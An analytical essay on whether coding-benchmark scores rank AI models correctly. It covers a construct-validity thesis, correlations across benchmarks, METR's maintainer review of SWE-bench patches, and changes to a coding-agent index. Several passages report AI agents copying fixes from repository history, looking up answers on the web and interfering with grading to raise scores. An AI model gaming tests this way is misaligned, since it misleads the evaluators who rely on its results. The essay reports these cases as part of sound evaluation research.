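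The best-known evidence that a flawed score can still rank models comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, and ran existing models on it. The models were less accurate than on the original test set, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

Models that score higher on one benchmark also tend to score higher on others. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared 4,395 language models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions. The average rank correlation between two sets was 0.64, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, two such sets rank a random pair of models in the same order about 73% of the time, compared with 50%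 by chance. This much agreement would be surprising if most scores came from tricks that work on only one benchmark.

### When the order changes

Unlike an image classifier, a coding agent may be able to look up the answer on the web, and some agents do this much more than others. Weak tests can also favour one system over another. Suppose system A fixes 60% of the problems and the tests accept 10% of its wrong patches, so it scores 64%. System B fixes only 50%, but the tests accept 40% of its wrong patches, so it scores 70% and ranks above A.

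Benchmark flaws can affect systems differently enough to change their ranking. In Jain's reruns of SWE-Bench Pro, sealing the environment lowered Composer 2.5's score by more than 20 points and Opus 4.6's by less than one. On SWE-bench Verified, Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered the leading agent's score enough to put the second agent ahead.

A well-known ranking of coding agents changed order in June 2026, when Artificial Analysis replaced one of the three benchmarks it combines. The company's *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records that DeepSWE replaced a set of SWE-Bench Pro problems. According to The Decoder, the company made the change because some models had copied fixes from the projects' stored history. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code with Fable 5 came first with 77.

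Copying alone doesn't explain Opus 4.8's earlier lead, because removing a rival's shortcuts can't raise GPT-5.5's own score. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on the SWE-Bench Pro problems. If the index weighted its three benchmarks equally then, as it does now, the 11-point rise in the agent's index score means it scored about 64 on DeepSWE.

That 33-point gain must come from the new problems and tests. GPT-5.5 may be better at building the features DeepSWE requires than at solving the old tasks, or the old tests may have rejected many of its correct patches. Copying may have helped Opus 4.8 too, but measuring how much would require running both agents on the same problems with copying blocked.

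The size of GPT-5.5's lead also depends on the setup. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports 70% for GPT-5.5 and 58% for Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE alone, with both models in the same simple harness. DeepSWE has 113 problems, so the standard error of that 12-point difference is about 6 points if the two scores are treated as independent. The lead is probably real, but it is close to what chance could produce. Fable 5's one-point lead at the top of the index is too small to be meaningful.

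Artificial Analysis now also gives zero to attempts that copied the answer or interfered with the grading. This stops agents from gaining by copying, but those with a habit of it will now rank lower than their skill warrants, because models that copied fixes could have solved most of those problems anyway. The ranking therefore reflects conduct as well as skill. Buyers may be happy with that, since a habit of breaking rules is a good reason to avoid an agent.

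Even a benchmark with perfect tests can't rank systems that all score near the top or the bottom. Claude Opus 5 failed only four problems in SWE-Bench Pro V2, so no system could beat it by more than four problems. Scores are near the bottom on ProgramBench, where agents must recreate 200 existing programs. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that no model had produced a program that passed every test. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on six programs (3%), and Opus 4.6 did so on five (2.5%).

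### Why benchmarks agree with each other

Much of the 0.64 average correlation in Kearns's data comes from model size. Larger models do better at almost everything, so two benchmarks will rank a mixture of small and large models similarly even if they measure different skills. When Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's size predicted, the average correlation fell to 0.48. At that level, two benchmarks agree on which of two randomly chosen models is better roughly 67% of the time. Buyers usually choose between a few of the strongest models, where size explains even less and agreement across thousands of models is a poor guide.

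Kearns wanted to separate size from ability. Researchers who apply ordinary factor analysis to benchmark scores tend to find one dominant factor and call it general ability. In Kearns's data this factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and it rose with model size. The proposed alternative, the "structured capabilities model", treats size as one influence on several underlying abilities, which in turn influence the scores:

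*B* = *L*[*w* log *n*] + *E*

Here *B* contains the scores and *n* is each model's number of parameters, the values set during training. The weights *w* describe how strongly size raises each ability, *L* describes how much each task depends on each ability, and *E* is what the rest of the formula doesn't explain. Kearns also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and the 100% limit, and found three sizeable abilities, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

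Rescaling the scores probably broke up the dominant factor, although Kearns credits the size term. In the thesis, a version with the rescaled scores and no size term gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%. The size term did improve two standard measures that balance a model's fit against its complexity.

A good account of abilities should also predict results on new tasks. Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how those abilities related to the missing task. The structured model predicted the top 20% of scores with an average squared error of 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an established method. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but chance could easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.64). This is weak evidence for Kearns's claim that the estimates are "construct valid".

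The thesis contains almost no direct evidence about coding. None of its 19 tasks involves writing a program, and the closest is identifying the shape that a piece of drawing code produces. It implies that agreement between coding benchmarks may reflect general ability or model size, which an evaluator has to rule out before attributing the agreement to programming skill.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for convergent and discriminant evidence across many more benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and grouped the rest by what their developers meant to measure. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. Benchmarks for safety concepts such as bias often disagreed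 even with others in the same group, though this may be because those concepts have several parts.

BBQ was built to measure social bias, but Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy scores ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable", but a model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

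The way a benchmark scores its answers mattered more than its subject. The researchers divided benchmarks into multiple choice, free answers that must match exactly, and free answers that a language model judges. They estimated that a shared format added 0.275 to the correlation between two benchmarks, while a shared concept added 0.138. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with a language-model judge and all others, the estimate for format rose to 0.526 and concept no longer added anything.

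Desai and colleagues' results apply to coding only by analogy, because their four capability groups are reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. They excluded every benchmark that takes more than one exchange with the model, which rules out tests of agents working on a codebase. They also didn't remove the effect of general ability, so their capability groups may be more distinct than they appear.

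But coding benchmarks have at least as much in common with each other as the benchmarks in that study do. Those in the SWE-bench family mostly take their problems from the same kind of source and grade solutions the same way. SWE-bench Verified even takes its problems from the original SWE-bench, so their results could hardly differ.

Shared leaks are worse because they can make benchmarks agree on the wrong order. For example, three agents might be able to fix 70%, 60% and 50% of the problems on each of two benchmarks by themselves, and gain 0, 15 and 30 percentage points by looking up fixes. They would then score 70%, 75% and 80% on both benchmarks, so the two would agree perfectly but rank the agents backwards. Agreement is much better evidence when the measures have different weaknesses, as automatic tests on public bugs and human review of work on private code do.

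### Would maintainers accept the patches?

Human review is also a more direct way to check whether a score predicts real work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written it.

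Maintainers can be inconsistent or fussy, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved 68% of these. METR then divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with approved patches for 34% of problems would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test-based score, and maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

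The size of the gap depends on how one measures it:

| Comparison with the test-based score | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acceptance, scaled to the human patches | 24.2 |
| Acceptance, unscaled | 34.9 |
| Maintainer thinks the patch is at least 80% of the way to acceptance, unscaled | 23.8 |
| Acceptance, scaled, without GPT-5 | 20.6 |

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Scaling by those limits instead of by 68% would give a gap of roughly 16 to 30 points, so the gap is real, but its exact size is unclear. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would inflate both the 68% and the gap.

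#### Wrong code and untidy code

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were false acceptances because they didn't fix the bug, contained new bugs, or broke code elsewhere in the project. Other patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Passing those wasn't a testing error, since the tests weren't designed to check style.

METR doesn't give percentages for the rejection reasons in its text, but The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes it as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of rejections to basic functional errors. Since only some rejections were for broken code, the 24-point gap overstates how often the tests accept it. Readers should discount the score only for functional errors if they treat it as a measure of bug-fixing skill, and for untidy patches too if they expect code that a team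 can use straight away.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 increased acceptance little further, but on many problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed outright, it wrote patches whose only fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality.

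GPT-5's results fit least well with the claim that tests at least rank models correctly. It passed the tests on 61 problems, one more than Claude Opus 4, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models. Leaving GPT-5 out lowers the average gap from 24.2 points to 20.6, so if METR weighted the models equally, GPT-5's gap was about 39 points. That would put its scaled acceptance rate at about a quarter, compared with an average of about a third for the four Claude models, even though it passed the tests on more problems than three of them did. These figures are rough because there were only 95 problems per model, but GPT-5 seems to have compared less well with the Claude models in maintainers' reviews than on the tests.

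METR itself doesn't conclude that people should stop comparing models by benchmark. It treats scores as one piece of evidence about usefulness.

#### How far the result carries

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and current models may do better or worse under review. METR found that test scores had risen 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5. Without GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and on scikit-learn the difference was reversed. The study therefore doesn't show that the gap is growing.

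METR also does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had a single attempt with one harness, while human contributors usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments. Better instructions about a project's standards might have prevented many of the style faults. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. But METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favored the models because real projects often require tests.

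METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. This result is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which found serious faults in at least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified, because with only 27 problems the true share could be as high as 19%.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. According to The Decoder, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. METR considers these estimates less stable than its main result. Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, said that capabilities double every three to six months, so even large gaps close quickly. At that rate, a model would need about 8 to 16 months to go from 8 minutes to 50. Test-based horizons would presumably also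 grow during that time, so a gap between tests and review could remain.

### How much work is left after a pass?

A rejected patch can still save a programmer time if it needs only small repairs. In an August 2025 note, METR estimated how much repair AI patches needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks (±19 percentage points). METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge.

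Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. METR estimated that those four needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one didn't do what the task required.

The estimate for all 15 patches was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that had failed. By METR's figures, a passing patch reduced the remaining work by 52 minutes and a failing one by 30. Pass-or-fail scoring therefore wrongly counts a failing patch as worthless and a passing one as finished. The actual savings would be smaller, because someone first has to read the patch and find its faults. The estimates are also rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original code, for projects with unusually high standards.

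Estimated time savings may not appear in practice. In another METR study from 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, at a time when the best models could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified. METR thinks that result is slightly less surprising given that maintainers would reject some code that passes the tests.

Benchmark developers have started to grade more of what maintainers care about. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE in its index with FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition that grades patches on whether a maintainer would merge them. In the current version, a patch scores zero if it fails any essential check and between 70% and 100% if it passes them all, depending on how many lesser requirements it meets. A language model judges whether patches meet these requirements. Researchers would have to compare its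 verdicts with those of real maintainers, as METR did for SWE-bench Verified, to show that the new score predicts acceptance better than the old tests did.
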